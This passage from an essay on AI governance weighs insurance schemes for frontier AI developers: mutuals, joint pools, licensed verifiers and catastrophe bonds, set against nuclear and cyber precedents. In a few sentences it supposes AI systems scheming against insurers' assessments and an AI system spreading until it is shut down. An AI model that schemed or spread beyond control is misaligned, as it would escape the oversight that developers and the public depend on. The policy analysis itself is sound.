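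After Three Mile Island, reactor owners formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), with the backing of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders). *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that safety improved greatly through operator accreditation, peer inspections and shared incident data, rewarded with premium discounts. It gives a similar account of anesthesia. Malpractice insurers and anesthesiologists studied past claims to find what had gone wrong, and insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who adopted safer practices. Deaths fell from one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s.

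Neither case had a comparison state like Illinois. Federal regulation of reactors also became stricter after the accident, and medicine improved in other ways, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement the discounts caused.

### Plans for insuring AI developers

Insurance can also make customers careless because someone else will pay for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance can still reduce harm overall if firms were taking too little care to begin with. For example, a developer worth $20 billion that could cause $100 billion in harm already has no financial reason to worry about the last $80 billion, so insurance can't weaken its concern about that part. An insurer that inspects the developer and charges for risk might lead it to take more care.

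Trout doesn't expect this to happen without government intervention, and proposes a law that would require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes but leave routine risks to the ordinary market. The law would bar pure captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. A developer with a captive would in effect be assessing its own safeguards. The law would also encourage the industry to form one specialized insurer, preferably a mutual. One reason to prefer a single insurer, given in Trout's earlier paper *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), is that safety research helps everyone, so competing insurers will underinvest in it unless they coordinate.

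*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes a mutual in which developers would insure one another and pay premiums based on their activity and riskiness. If developers wouldn't form one, the government could make insurers offer coverage through a joint pool like American Nuclear Insurers (ANI). Trout expects that premiums would then be higher and relations more hostile than under a mutual.

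*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, September 2026) argues for a mutual, owned by the frontier companies, that would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool money for safety research. All three authors have ties to the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that helps insurers price AI risk and would presumably benefit if insurance became compulsory. Trout completed the research for the 2025 paper before joining the company, which did not fund it.

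Other proposals rely on private verifiers, which the state would license to certify that developers meet safety goals it sets. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire such verifiers, and Connecticut has already passed a law creating a pilot program with up to five. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay the organizations that judge them. It recommends compulsory liability insurance instead, because insurers would risk their own capital on their assessments.

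Catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes, would spread the risk among investors. Investors put, say, $500 million into a locked account, and the developer pays them interest. If a defined catastrophe happens within about three years, the money goes to the victims. Otherwise, the investors get it back. Investors would demand more interest from a developer with weak safeguards.

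The proposals differ in who would judge a safeguard and how they would find out about a mistake:

| | Who sets the discount | Likely evidence | What would correct it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specialized insurer or joint pool | Its underwriters | Inspections and red teams | New tests at renewal, and claims |
| Mutual | Staff who answer to all the members | The same, plus members' incident reports | Reviews of incidents, and extra payments from members after a large loss |
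| Licensed verifier | Nobody, because the developer passes or fails | An audit against the state's goals | The threat of losing the license |
| Catastrophe bond | Investors | A risk model and public news | Changes in the bond's price |

A bond's price could change within hours of news of a universal jailbreak, faster than any regulator could respond. But investors can't inspect a developer, so they would depend on a modeling firm, which the developer would probably pay. They would also charge extra for uncertainty about the risk. Suppose the yearly chance of the catastrophe is 0.5%, so the expected loss on the bond is $2.5 million a year, and investors demand another $15 million because they don't trust the estimate. A safeguard that halves the risk would then cut the developer's cost from $17.5 million to $16.25 million, or 7%.

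### What cyber insurers learned

The closest existing market is insurance against cyberattacks, and the legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff regard it as a warning. They argued in 2025 that liability insurers probably won't price AI coverage in a way that makes developers safer. For years, cyber insurers judged a company's security from long questionnaires that the company filled in itself once a year, so it could claim a safeguard just by ticking a box.

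Trout accepts much of this criticism but thinks insurers have begun to solve the problem. They now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses, with help from the large cloud companies, and they agree on a few measures to require of customers, such as a second login step. Trout adds that red teams can test a live AI system cheaply, which nobody can do with a nuclear accident.

Replacing forms with scans is an improvement, although a scan, like a home inspection, mostly just shows whether a safeguard is present. Trout also expects intelligent adversaries to matter less for AI insurance than for cyber insurance, at least if AI systems aren't scheming. That seems wrong for the catastrophes most relevant here, since someone who uses AI to build a bioweapon or a computer worm is an intelligent adversary.

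Cyber insurance has another problem, which better scans won't fix. A liability insurer pays only when a court would hold its customer responsible, so it can save money by hiding fault as well as by preventing harm. After some cyberattacks, insurers provided lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. If AI insurers did the same, the records needed to correct a credit would never exist. Trout proposes requiring disclosure and making developers liable for certain catastrophes whether or not they were at fault. An insurer would then gain little by concealing the cause.

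Trout also argues that insurance can help even if insurers can't tell a safe AI system from a dangerous one. Cyber insurance is profitable despite its pricing problems because company size and industry predict total losses fairly well. Premiums based on such measures would still discourage developers from expanding recklessly. That may be true, but insurers would have to give up on credits for safeguards, as the EU did when it based banks' charges on size alone.

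### Whether losing money makes insurers careful

*The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (Schwarcz and Kenneth Abraham, 2022) questions the general theory. Trout lists the failures that skeptics have documented, such as insurers not controlling moral hazard, being unable to coordinate, and underpricing risks to win customers.

Underpricing is a particular danger with rare catastrophes. In the first example of a risk charge, an insurer that accepted the claimed 90% reduction when the true reduction was 50% would collect premiums for an average of 2,000 years before it had to pay. The managers who won the business would have retired long before then, so a threat to the company's capital may have little effect on the people who set the discount.

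A single insurer would at least have no rivals to undercut. Trout also points to evidence that insurers can price rare disasters reasonably well when they know they are covering them. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated the chance of a serious incident at about one in 400 for each year a reactor ran, while the latest government report estimated it at one in 20,000. The insurers' figure turned out to be the right order of magnitude. This suggests that insurers can be suitably pessimistic about a whole industry, but it doesn't show that they could tell which reactors deserved a discount.

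Insurers can also refuse to cover AI risks. Some had begun to exclude them from their policies by January 2026, when Trout reported that OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't buy as much coverage as they wanted. Insurers also excluded terrorism after losing $32.5 billion in the attacks of September 11, 2001, until the government stepped in. If nobody will sell a policy, regulators can't use premiums to learn what a safeguard is worth. This is the main argument for a compulsory pool or a mutual, neither of which depends on insurers choosing to take part.

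### Members who go easy on one another

A mutual has its own weakness, because the developers who decide on the discounts also receive them and could all benefit from being lenient with one another. Suppose five developers share all losses equally. If only one gets a credit that is too large by $10 million a year, the other four bear $8 million of the shortfall and have good reason to object. If all five do, each saves $10 million a year in premiums, and they have to make up the difference only if there is a catastrophe. Victims or taxpayers bear any losses beyond what the mutual can pay.

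Trout replies that no single member would control the board, and that members would press one another to be careful because one company's disaster would damage the whole industry. Such pressure seems to have worked for nuclear power. But when the utilities set up INPO, most had regional monopolies and lost little by opening their plants to one another. AI developers compete for the same customers, and Anthropic has withheld evidence from a METR report because it might help rivals. A mutual would probably need its own permanent inspectors, who could not pass on what they saw. It would also need some outsiders on the committee that sets discounts.

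NEIL can demand up to ten times a member's annual premium after large losses, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited and Subsidiary*, though it has never done so. If an AI mutual copied this rule, a credit for safeguards would lower both a developer's premium and the most it could owe after a disaster. A 75% credit on a $20 million premium would cut the premium to $5 million and the maximum extra payment from $200 million to $50 million. The lower maximum would apply even if the disaster proved the developer's safeguards worthless. The mutual could avoid this by basing extra payments on premiums before any credit.

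### Harm larger than any insurer's capital

None of these schemes comes close to covering the worst outcomes. The nuclear system can pay about $16 billion, while Trout cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the US about $16 trillion. Trout argues that spreading the cost is not the main purpose, because an insurer with a great deal to lose will study the risk, monitor its customers and insist on strong safeguards, even if it could pay for only part of a catastrophe.

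But an insurer with limited capital bears only part of the cost of a wrong credit. Suppose the insurer in the earlier example could pay at most $15 billion of the $100 billion in harm. It would undercharge for its own share by $6 million a year if it credited 90% instead of 50%. The public would bear another $34 million a year of uncompensated risk, which wouldn't appear in the insurer's accounts.

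The limit also changes which safeguards earn a discount. A safeguard that halved the chance of the disaster would halve the insurer's expected claims. But one that reduced the damage from $100 billion to $20 billion would earn no discount, because the insurer would pay its full $15 billion either way. Detecting an outbreak quickly, or shutting down an AI system that is spreading, might reduce damage in this way. The government would have to credit such safeguards separately, for instance in the fee that Trout proposed in 2024 for indemnifying developers against losses too large to insure.
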